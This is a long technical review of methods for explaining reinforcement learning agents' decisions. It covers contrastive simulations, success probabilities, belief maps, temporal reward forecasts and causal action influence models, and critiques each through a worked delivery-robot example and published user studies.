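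In the paper's example, the agent crosses a small grid from the bottom left to the top right. Going through a forest on the way adds a small penalty, and traps and a monster end the episode. For the delivery robot, the concepts could include "in the hall" and "person nearby", and the outcomes could include "delivered" and "collided".

An explanation can include only outcomes that someone has named in advance. If the designers had not named "passes a person" as an outcome, the six people in the hall would never appear in an answer.

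### Turning the question into a policy

In the grid example, a user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Before the method can simulate this foil, it needs a policy that says what to do in every state. It builds one by adding a query value Q_I to the learned Q-value Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The query value favours the actions that the user asked about, and the agent picks actions from Q_f in its usual way. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the agent through the user's exact moves, because the agent can still deviate when that earns more reward in the long run, which keeps the simulation closer to its real behaviour. The weight w = exp(−(d/σ)²) shrinks the query value as the distance d from the state where the question arose increases. The weight is 37% at a distance of σ and 2% at 2σ, so the simulated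 agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy.

For the robot to enter the hall, the query value has to add more than 2 to the hall's Q-value of 4. The paper states this aim in general terms: the foil action should end up with a higher value than the original one. However, the formula it prints for the reward from which the agent learns Q_I doesn't achieve the aim. With γ for the discount factor, the formula is

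R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here a_f is the foil action, a_t is the action the agent would have taken, γ_f is a separate discount factor for the query value, and ε is a positive number that sets how strongly to prefer the foil. The bracket compares immediate rewards. At the junction both first steps give a reward of −0.5, so the bracket is zero, the hall gets no bonus, and the simulated "foil" robot takes the corridor. The two paths are then identical, so there is no difference to report.

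If the first step into the hall carried a penalty of 1, the bracket would be −0.5, so the formula would penalise the hall and push the robot further from the route the user asked about. Only a foil with a higher immediate reward receives a bonus, and even that bonus may be too small to outweigh later losses. The ratio of discount factors causes another conflict. According to the text, setting γ_f to 0 forces the agent to take the foil action near the starting state, but in the formula it makes the whole reward zero.

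One fix that fits the stated aim is to replace the bracket with the difference in long-run value, Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f), and drop the discount ratio. At the junction this difference is 2, so with ε = 0.1 the bonus is 2.2, which raises the hall's value to 6.2, just above the corridor's.

Even after this repair, the fading weight can still produce the wrong route. Suppose the robot could turn round in the hall. After one step, carrying on would be worth 4.5 and going back to take the corridor would be worth 5.5. If the bonus had already faded, the simulated robot would turn back, and the user would see a route they hadn't asked about. When a route leaves no choices after its first step, as the hall does in the original example, it is simpler to force that step and let the simulation run.

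### A path without the collision

The method simulates both policies from the same state for a fixed number of steps. At each step it can take the most probable next state, which gives a single path for each policy. It translates the paths into concepts and outcomes, then reports either those that occur on the agent's path but not the foil's, or all the differences between the two. A template turns the result into a sentence about the coming actions, the situations the agent will meet, and the good and bad outcomes.

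This method fails to explain the robot's choice. The last step through the hall ends in a delivery nine times in ten, so the most probable path contains no collision. Both paths end in delivery, so the difference between them leaves it out. It also leaves out the number of steps, because a set lists each item only once. The only remaining difference is that the robot would pass people in the hall and nobody in the corridor. This is true, but it didn't influence the choice, because the reward contains no penalty for passing people.

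A user who added up the rewards along the two paths would conclude that the robot had made a mistake, because the collision-free trip through the hall earns 8 and the trip through the corridor earns only 6. The robot chose the corridor because of the 10% risk of a collision in the hall, which the simulation leaves out. The same problem arises in the grid world of van der Waa and colleagues, where moves occasionally go astray. If an agent kept its distance from a trap in case it slipped, the simulation would not show the slip it was guarding against.

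Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the method for considering only the most likely path. That path can still be unlikely. In their taxi simulation, each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, so a ten-move trip has only a 35% chance of finishing without delay, although no other single sequence is more likely. Choosing the most probable state at each step may also miss the most probable path. If a robot had a 60% chance of entering a lobby with ten equally likely exits and a 40% chance of entering a lift with one exit, the method would choose the lobby, even though each complete path through it has a probability of only 6%, compared with 40% for the lift.

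Van der Waa and colleagues mention the alternative of building a Markov chain that keeps the probability of every state at every step. For the hall, the chain would end with "delivered, 90%; collided, 10%". Their outcome translation already gives probabilities, so these only need to be included in the explanation. Another remedy is to show several paths, as in a 2023 method described by Saulières that summarises the future as a best case, a worst case and a most probable case. The robot's worst case in the hall would be the collision, though the user would still need to know how likely it is.

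The difference between one path and an average over many also matters when users judge a decision afterwards. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) studies a simulated robot that searches a grid for a missing person. Finding the person is worth 500 and visiting a marked cell is worth 3. After a search, the user draws the path the robot should have taken, which the method uses as the foil.

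In their main example, the robot found the person and earned a discounted reward of 270. The user, who by then knew where the person was, drew a path that would have earned 334. The explanation instead compares the two over all the places where the person might have been:

| | Finds the person | Visits the marked cell |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 |
| User's path | 0.296 | 0.684 |

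These are discounted frequencies, so an early success counts for more than a late one. Multiplying them by the rewards gives about 366 for the robot's policy and 150 for the user's path. The delivery robot has the same hindsight problem, because nine times out of ten the hall would have turned out better than the corridor.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the user. The drawn path is a fixed list of moves, whereas the robot's policy responds to what its sensors detect. A person who proposed that path would probably change course if they saw the target. Kraske and colleagues name this as a problem for future work.

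### What 82 people preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues also ran an online pilot survey in which 82 participants saw prepared examples of explanations for the grid world. The examples differed in whether they explained the next action or the whole policy, and in whether they contrasted the agent's choice with its second-best option or listed all the consequences. Participants compared the examples in pairs and chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent. They then indicated which properties had guided their choices, such as length, amount of information, or a focus on near or distant consequences. They tended to favour explanations that covered the policy and gave ample information.

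The researchers suggest that participants may have found an explanation of one action trivial because the best next move in such a simple grid was usually obvious. The preference might weaken or reverse in a task where single actions are puzzling.

The survey also measured only what people liked. Participants did not have to predict the agent's next move or find a fault in its policy, so their answers don't show what they learned, and people may find a longer explanation more helpful even when it isn't. They read prepared examples, so their answers don't depend on whether the method works, and the survey would not have revealed the fault in the reward formula or the missing collision risk. Participants also did not ask their own questions, which the method is meant to answer.

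### How simulation errors grow

Even a method that keeps all the probabilities depends on its transition model. Van der Waa's 2018 paper allows this model to be learned, so Ruggeri and colleagues overstate their objection that the method assumes a fully known one. But a learned model predicts one step ahead, so a longer simulation has to start each prediction from the previous one. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains models to predict the flight of small drones, explains that after the first step the model works from a state that is already slightly wrong, and the error carries into every later prediction.

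The growth depends on how the system treats small differences. Suppose the model makes an error of at most e at each step, and that one step can multiply an existing error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error's growth as roughly eL^H/(L − 1), citing a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. With e = 1 cm and L = 1.5, the error could reach 8 cm after the hall's four steps and 49 cm after the corridor's eight. The forecast for the longer route would be less accurate, although the explanation presents the two side by side. If L is 0.5, earlier errors halve at each step and the total never reaches 2 cm. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared how the system, the data and the model's training affect the error,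 and found that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on its size and shape.

Collisions are particularly hard to predict because an error of a few centimetres in the robot's position can change whether the explanation reports that it brushes past a person or hits them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact between objects and sudden changes in dynamics among the conditions that make long simulations fragile. It reviews several remedies, such as periodically correcting the simulation against real observations, and concludes that they help but none eliminates the problem.

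A model trained on the robot's own trips will be least reliable for the foil, the route the user asks about, because a trained robot that always takes the corridor collects little experience of the hall. If the query value is learned inside the model, the simulated foil can also favor actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

Sampling also adds noise. Simulated trips from a learned model cover only a fraction of the possible futures (Ruggeri et al.). Even with a perfect model, a set of ten simulated trips through the hall would contain no collision 35% of the time.

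*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) runs a model backwards to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen the action the user wanted. For the robot, this might be a state in which the hall is nearly empty. Unlike a forecast of what would follow from the foil, this kind of explanation shows what would have to change for the agent to choose it. In a user study, these explanations made people better at identifying what in the environment had caused an agent to fail.

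### Counting successes

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) avoids simulation and predicts only the probability that the agent will complete its task. For the robot, this probability is 90% in the hall and 100% in the corridor, so the explanation consists entirely of the risk that the most probable path left out. The paper compares three ways to obtain the probability.

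The simplest method uses a memory of past episodes to estimate the probability that an action will lead to success. The agent stores every state and action of an episode, and if the episode ends in success, it adds one to a success count for each state-action pair. The probability is this count divided by the total number of times the agent took that action in that state. The memory grows with the number and length of the episodes, so the method can't be used for large tasks.

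The agent can instead learn the probability in a table of the same size as its Q-table:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The flag φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. P is in effect a second, undiscounted Q-value whose only reward is 1 for success. Storing P roughly doubles the memory the agent needs.

The last way needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly:

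P ≈ (1 − σ) · [½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1]

R is the reward for completing the task, and σ is the share of moves that go astray, which a person must supply. The result is clipped to between 0 and 1. The conversion assumes that the agent earns a single reward at the end, so a lower Q-value means only that the reward is further away, and the result measures distance more than risk. With R = 10 and σ = 0, the conversion gives the delivery robot 80% for the hall and 89% for the corridor, but the true figures are 90% and 100%. A perfectly safe twelve-step route with the same Q-value as the hall, 4, would also get 80%.

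Cruz and colleagues tested all three methods in a simulated building with six rooms and two equally good paths to the goal. Some of the rooms had exits that ended the attempt in failure. The conversion's estimates came closest to the memory's, with a mean squared error below 0.01. This is weaker support than it seems, because Cruz and colleagues had shaped the conversion to fit the other two methods, and because distance to the goal and the chance of success are correlated in this building.

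The figures also depend on what the agent happened to practise. After 50 episodes, the memory-based figures were 48% for going left and 70% for going right, although the paths were symmetrical. In a second experiment, where 10% of moves did not go as intended, they were 69% for left and 51% for right. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which path the agent explored first. After 300 episodes, the figures for the two directions were nearly equal.

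For a robot arm that sorts objects using camera images, only the conversion from Q-values to probabilities was practical. It gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object, from a Q-value of about 0.45 out of a possible total reward of 3, and a 38% chance for moving left. The agent cannot keep a table of camera images, so there was no memory to check these estimates against. In a trial with a real robot and one user, which Cruz and colleagues call a proof of concept, the robot justified a move by a "95.8% probability of reaching the table" or by a Q-value of 0.744. Non-experts will probably find the percentage clearer, but they are also likely to take it literally, which a converted Q-value doesn't justify.

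Even an exact probability of success may not be the reason for an agent's choice. If the corridor took thirteen steps, its value would be 3.5 and the robot would choose the hall, where it succeeds less often. The probabilities would then favor the corridor, so they would not explain why the robot chose the hall.

### Recording expectations during training

A simulation shows what will happen when the agent acts. An engineer may also want to know what future the agent's Q-values are based on, even if that prediction is wrong. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that nobody can recover this prediction from a trained agent, and that the agent has to record it while it learns.

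Yau and colleagues argue from a small example in which the agent starts by going up or down. On either branch, one further action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 1. An agent that picks the better action gets 2 on both branches, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent plans to take. Someone who sees only that value cannot tell which states the agent expects to visit. They conclude that no explanation produced after training can be guaranteed correct when a task has several optimal policies.

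This conclusion applies to someone who has only the values. Some post hoc methods still work, because a person who can run the trained agent can watch where it goes, and CrystalBox trains its predictor from such runs. Sometimes the value is enough for someone who also knows the rewards and the possible outcomes. The last step through the hall has two possible outcomes and is worth 9.5 − 40p, where p is the collision risk, so a value of 5.5 means the robot's risk estimate is 10%. With three possible outcomes, many combinations of probabilities would fit the same value.

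A newer result reaches a different conclusion for more capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals, with a limited shortfall from the best possible performance, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's policy and its goals. The two results are compatible because the delivery robot has only one goal and two Q-values at the junction, so its choices reveal far less than those of an agent that must reach many different goals.

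Yau and colleagues' remedy is a belief map H, which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, discounted in the same way as the rewards. The agent updates it together with the Q-value:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a map with 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. For the hall, the robot's map would contain one visit to each of the four steps, 0.9 visits to "delivered" and 0.1 to "collided". Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 4 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 4, which is the hall's Q-value.

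This match holds throughout training. If the robot collides when α = 0.1, the map's collision entry for the last step rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and the Q-value falls from 5.5 to 1.9, as the new entries imply. Yau and colleagues prove the general case by induction. Both tables start at zero, so they agree at the beginning, and every update mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions, so they still agree afterwards. The proof requires the reward to be a fixed function of state and action. Luck decides the result in blackjack, so Yau and colleagues had to add separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust, much as the robot needs "delivered" and "collided".

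The blackjack experiment shows what the belief map adds to a simulation. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The weaker agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map overstated the chance of going bust, which explains its caution. A simulation of the same agent would use the true odds of the cards, so it would not contain the misjudged odds.

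The map and the simulation also differed in a task where a cart has to balance a pole, but for another reason. The simulation produced the same path every time because the physics is deterministic. The agent, however, received its position and speed only in coarse bins, so its map was spread over many possible futures. In a taxi task, comparing the maps for the two best actions revealed two equally good routes, the same ambiguity as in the theoretical example. In another state, the comparison showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

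The number of map entries rises steeply with the size of the task. Each combination of state and action needs a map covering every combination, so the taxi's 500 states and 6 actions require 9 million entries. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but they start from random values, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and to "correct" behaviour that was sound. They suggest recording visits to named concepts instead of raw states, which would make the maps smaller and similar to the translations of van der Waa and colleagues.

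"Intention" is a strong word for what the map contains, because the map lists everything the agent's values anticipate, including side effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a test by the legal philosopher Duff, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. A robot in the hall expects to pass six people, and they would appear in its map if the states recorded them. The trip would still succeed if the hall were empty, but not if the robot delivered nothing. Someone still has to compare the map with the rewards to see which of the expected events the agent is pursuing.

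### Forecasts for each step

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show their order. In the taxi task, the outward and return journeys overlapped on the map until the trip was well under way. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* keeps the order by having the Q-network predict the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later, instead of a single sum. These numbers add up to the Q-value, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest total. Training compares the network's forecast for two steps ahead with the one-step-ahead forecast it makes a step later, and does the same for forecasts further ahead.

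For example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. The step-by-step forecasts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for the chest and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for the coins. They show that the total reward is the same before discounting and that the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

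The researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari games to forecast their future rewards. The new agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. In *Space Invaders*, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. In *Seaquest*, the forecasts for "fire" and "wait" showed the same reward at slightly different times, so the choice made no lasting difference, which a single Q-value could not have shown.

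Forecasts of total reward still hide the robot's risk. The event probabilities from Ruggeri and colleagues' temporal policy decomposition make it visible:

| Step in the hall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Probability of delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability of collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The event probabilities show that the 5.5 at the fourth step combines a likely delivery with a possible crash, whereas the number alone looks like a modest gain. If the events cover every possibility and each has a fixed reward, the method can also calculate the expected rewards from the probabilities. It needs no transition model, so it avoids the errors that build up along a simulated path.

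In one of Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi examples, the policy chose to drive south. The forecast showed a pickup after about two steps and a drop-off after seven, but also a probability of about 0.5 that traffic would make the taxi run out of fuel at the sixth step. If it had driven east, the taxi would have refueled first. But the eastern route was longer and eventually carried a comparable risk, so south was still the better choice under the given rewards. A designer seeing these odds might well decide that the penalty for running out of fuel was too low, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using the method this way.

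Like CrystalBox's predictions, the forecasts describe what the policy will encounter, not the expectations built into the agent's Q-values. Temporal policy decomposition would show that the weak blackjack player stops early, but not that it does so because it overestimates the risk of going bust. The separate probabilities also don't show which events would occur together. Even when the taxi starts with 10 units of fuel, early traffic can send it to the petrol station. The chart shows some probability of refuelling and a high probability of a drop-off, which a reader could mistake for one trip that includes both. A few complete simulated trips beside the chart, including one with early traffic, would prevent this misreading.

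## How does a causal model answer "why" and "why not"?

A forecast of the two routes shows the robot passing six people in the hall and nobody in the corridor. It does not show whether the people matter, because it lists events without showing which ones cause which. Causal methods add these links. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known causal method, which follows a chain of causes from the agent's action to its reward.

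### Variables, equations and causes

The method builds on structural causal models, as the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. Such a model has outside (exogenous) variables, whose values it takes as given, and inside (endogenous) variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. Formally, the model is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists both kinds of variables and the values each variable can take, and F contains one equation F_X for every inside variable X. Once the outside variables have values, the equations determine the values of the inside variables.

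A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Six yes-or-no variables describe the situation: whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it has coffee, whether it is at the user's location, and whether the user has coffee. Rain is an outside variable because nothing the robot does affects it. The user has coffee if the robot has coffee (C = 1) and is at the user's location (L = 1). The printed equation is C + L, but it should be the product C × L because the text requires both conditions.

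The equations work in one direction, from cause to effect. Emptying the robot's cup before it arrives leaves the user without coffee, but keeping the robot dry does not stop the rain. This direction distinguishes a causal model from a table of correlations. It also lets the model answer what-if questions, by changing one variable by hand, recomputing the others and checking whether the event still happens.

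A set of variables and their values is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened under some other values. The follow-up names C = 1 and L = 1 together as the cause of the user having coffee. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) adds the condition that no smaller part of a cause may itself be a cause. Under that condition, the coffee and the location are separate causes, since removing either one leaves the user without coffee. An explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't already know.

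### One equation for each action

An agent's action determines which causal relationships apply, so Madumal and colleagues give a variable a separate equation for each action that affects it. They call the result an action influence model. The equation F_X.A gives the effect on variable X when the agent takes action A. In a diagram of the model, each arrow is labelled with an action.

Their main example is a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the opponent's. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. Nine variables describe the game:

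- the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S) and barracks (B);
- the number, health and location of the agent's own units, with Aₙ for the number;
- the enemy's location;
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.

Army size depends on the depots and the barracks only when the agent trains a unit, so its equation is F_Aₙ.train(S, B). The last two variables, destroyed units and destroyed buildings, have no outgoing arrows. Madumal and colleagues define such variables as reward variables.

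### From a chain to an answer

Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot. A program starts at S, the variable that this action changes directly, and follows the arrows to the reward variables. More depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. The complete explanation lists every variable on this chain with its current value.

In a large graph, that would be too much to take in, so the minimally complete explanation keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before the rewards. The first is the immediate reason for the action. The others represent the goal, which Madumal and colleagues include because psychological research by McClure and Hilton found goals to be the most important part of explaining an action. The depot example keeps its whole chain, because the only variable between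 the first one and the rewards is the size of the army, which comes immediately before the rewards.

For a "why not" question, the program builds one explanation for the action the agent took (the fact) and one for the action the user asks about (the foil), then reports the variables whose values differ between the two. In the worked example, the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it did not build barracks.

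| | Workers | Depots | Barracks | Army | Units destroyed | Buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual values | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the contrastive explanation consists of S = 1, S = 3 and the two reward variables. A template turns this into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out both numbers, although "one depot rather than three" is the most informative part of the result.

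It is unclear how the method arrives at 3 depots. Under the formal definition, the program keeps the variables that come before the foil action at their current values and uses the equations to compute those that come after it. Simulating the action of building barracks should then raise the number of barracks from 2 to 3 and leave the number of depots at 1. In the example, the number of depots rises to 3 instead, and the number of barracks stays at 2. Madumal and colleagues describe the 3 as the optimal or maximum number of depots at that moment, and the counterfactual values as the conditions under which the agent would choose barracks. The intended answer seems to be that the agent is short of depots and will build barracks once it has three.

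That would be a good answer, but it is about the agent's preferences. We can't compute those from the equations alone, because the equations describe how depots, barracks and soldiers affect one another.

### The robot's graph

A graph for the delivery robot can be very small. The numbers of people in the hall (6) and in the corridor (0) are outside variables. The number of people the robot meets, P, is an inside variable with one equation for each action: P equals the first number if the robot takes the hall and the second if it takes the corridor. An arrow leads from P to delivery, D, the only reward variable. If every person adds equally to the risk of a collision, and D is the chance of a delivery, its equation is

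D = 1 − P/60

The equations give P = 0 and D = 1 for the corridor, and P = 6 and D = 0.9 for the hall. P is the variable the action changes directly, it comes immediately before the reward, and it differs between the routes. The contrastive explanation is therefore that the robot took the corridor to meet 0 people rather than 6, for the sake of delivery.

Unlike a forecast, this answer shows that the people matter because they endanger the delivery, so a user can tell that leaving them undisturbed is not one of the robot's goals. However, this reason comes from the arrow between P and D, which a person drew. If a railing separated the robot from the crowd, the arrow and the explanation would both be wrong.

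In a longer causal chain, the minimally complete explanation can leave out a useful step. Suppose the graph ran from people met to a blocked path, to a collision, to delivery. The explanation would mention the people, the collision and the delivery, but not the blocked path. An engineer deciding whether to give the robot better brakes or a narrower body might need to know about the blocked path.

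The method also cannot weigh reasons against each other. If the designers added the number of steps to the model, with an arrow to a second reward variable, energy, the explanation would include the steps because they also differ between the routes. The explanation would then be that the robot took the corridor to meet 0 people rather than 6 and to take 8 steps rather than 4, for the sake of delivery and energy. The extra steps are a disadvantage of the corridor, but the explanation lists them as a reason for taking it. A reward chart avoids this mistake because each bar has a sign and a size.

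### Fitting the equations

People draw the causal graph, and a program learns the equations while the agent trains. The program stores each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these experiences and adjusts only the equations that belong to the action taken. For example, when the StarCraft agent builds a supply depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

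Each equation is a regression, a formula fitted to predict one variable from others. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. For StarCraft II, fitting took 0.14 seconds with linear regression and 3.3 seconds with neural networks. The neural networks brought little or no gain in most of their tests.

Learning the equations resembles learning a transition model, which Madumal and colleagues consider hard. They argue that their task is easier because the graph limits which variables each equation may use, and because a rough equation can be good enough for an explanation. They also think that a person can specify the direction of cause and effect fairly easily, and that it can be tested against data.

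With regression, a coincidence can still look like an effect. Suppose the hall is crowded mainly at lunchtime, when cleaners have also just washed the floor, and the robot collides because it skids. If the graph contains the crowd but not the wet floor, the fitted equation will attribute the collisions to the crowd. A variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder, and the program can correct for it only if the graph includes it.

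The training data must also vary. If the hall had exactly six people in it on every training trip, the program could learn that taking the hall leads to delivery nine times in ten, but not what would happen with three people there.

The method needs a ready-made graph, which Madumal and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness and Saulières singles out as its shortcoming. Later researchers have learned graphs from data, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023). Nashed and Goldman point out two other strong assumptions: the agent must choose from a discrete set of actions, and the graph must have end points that can serve as rewards.

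Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to tying arrows to actions when an agent commands many units at once. In a strategy game, many simultaneous moves by both sides can cause one change, so no single action belongs on the arrow. Some arrows are also trivial. Attacking units always have an arrow to the enemy's base because attacking is all they can do, and a person would learn as much by watching the game.

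### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues first tested their models by task prediction, reasoning that a model is of little use to a person if it cannot predict what the agent will do next. Without using the agent's policy, the program predicts the next value of each variable from its equation and compares it with the current value. It then predicts that the agent will take the action associated with the largest change, on the grounds that a good agent will do whatever has the biggest impact.

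For the delivery robot, the rule fails. Taking the hall would raise the number of people met from 0 to 6, and taking the corridor would leave it at 0, so the program wrongly predicts the hall. If the graph also counts steps, the largest change is the corridor's 8, and the prediction becomes correct, but for a bad reason. If the graph instead records the energy used, at 0.5 per step, the corridor's change shrinks to 4 and the program predicts the hall again. The rule as printed compares raw numbers, so its result can depend on the units.

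The follow-up compared these predictions with those of a small decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices. For the causal equations, the table shows the best figures from the three kinds of regression. A blind guess picks every action equally often.

| Environment | Actions | Blind guess | Causal equations | Copy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 25% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
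| CartPole | 2 | 50% | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 17% | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 25% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 33% | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | continuous | – | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The equations predict actions about equally well in CartPole and Taxi once guessing is taken into account. Their accuracy is 86% in CartPole and 74% in Taxi, but CartPole has only two actions, so guesses are right more often there. The equations cover 72% of the distance between guessing and perfect prediction in CartPole, and 69% in Taxi. No simple guessing rate applies to BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, because its actions are continuous forces at four joints. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle such actions accurately.

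Blind guessing may be too low a standard for comparison. If the StarCraft agent attacked nine times out of ten, a program that always answered "attack" would be right 90% of the time. Madumal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took each action, so it is hard to judge how good 94.7% accuracy is.

The copy of the policy did better in all six environments, though only slightly in LunarLander. We would expect this if the causal equations lack information about the agent. The copy was also very simple, with no more end points than the agent had actions.

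### A study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people. They divided 120 online participants equally among four groups. The first saw only videos of the StarCraft agent. The second also received explanations from an older method by Khan and colleagues, which names a relevant variable that an action is likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth received causal explanations from a more detailed graph.

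Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five short clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, as often as they liked. Each answer came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Afterwards they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction. Four of these clips involved causal chains that had appeared before, and the other four required participants to combine chains.

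| Condition | Mean score out of 16 | Advantage over video only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 |
| Video only | 8.53 | – | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The causal group also outscored the relevant-variable group, by 1.97 points (p = 0.034). The paper's text matches the p-values 0.006 and 0.034 to the wrong pairs of groups, but its table lists them correctly. The detailed graph had no significant advantage over any other condition.

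Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", although giving that answer every time would have scored 8, close to the video-only group's mean. When Madumal and colleagues rescored it as 0, the causal group's mean stayed at 10.90 and the video-only group's fell only to 8.47. These scores correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and 4.2 without any explanations. The gain is a little over one prediction in eight, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.1.

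It is less certain whether participants had learned the agent's reasons or only how the game works. The explanations include facts about the game, such as that an army needs depots and barracks. Someone who knows these facts can better predict a competent player, whatever that player's actual reasons. People who reported more experience with StarCraft II did not score higher, which counts against the idea that game knowledge explains the scores. However, Madumal and colleagues suggest this may be because the scenario differed from the standard game. Within the causal group, the number of questions a participant asked was also unrelated to the score.

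Participants rated the explanations on four five-point scales. Causal explanations scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The difference between causal explanations and video alone was significant only for sufficient detail. Neither difference was significant on the fourth scale, which measured how well participants felt they understood. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings like these measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it works, so the prediction scores are the stronger evidence.

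The explanations had no significant effect on any of the trust ratings, which covered how predictable, reliable and safe participants found the agent and how much confidence they had in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that this agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, a rise in trust would have been a bad result.

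The follow-up tested causal explanations with 90 people and three StarCraft scenarios. In the scenario closest to the original, participants predicted 53% of actions correctly with causal explanations and 38% without any explanation. The figures were 71% and 62% in a rescue mission, and 50% and 46% in a task where participants worked with the agent. Only the first difference was significant, and only in a test that treated all predictions as independent, although each person made four. A t-test of the same difference gave p = 0.056. Accuracy was higher with causal explanations in all three scenarios, but the advantage was smaller and less certain than the first study suggests.

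### The environment's causes and the agent's reasons

The follow-up itself raises the main objection to the method, which is that the equations model the environment and not the policy. They can show why an action would be sensible, which may differ from why the agent took it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that every standard reinforcement learning environment can be modelled as a structural causal model. For example, such a model of the building would be correct before anyone had trained a robot to work there.

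A badly trained robot might take the hall. The building hasn't changed, so the graph and equations are the same, and the method gives the explanation that the robot took the hall to meet 6 people rather than 0, for the sake of delivery. A user might notice that this makes no sense. But the template presents every action as the more desirable one, so it would present a less obvious mistake that way too.

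The equations are connected to the agent because they are fitted to its own training experience. If unlucky training trips had made the robot overestimate the hall's risk, the regression would overestimate it too. But the regression cannot show whether the robot's choice depended on that risk.

*General agents contain world models* offers one reply to the objection by proving that agents with sufficiently varied goals must have learned a model of their environment. But the proof shows only that the policy contains this model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof also does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because these agents can be optimal without any model.

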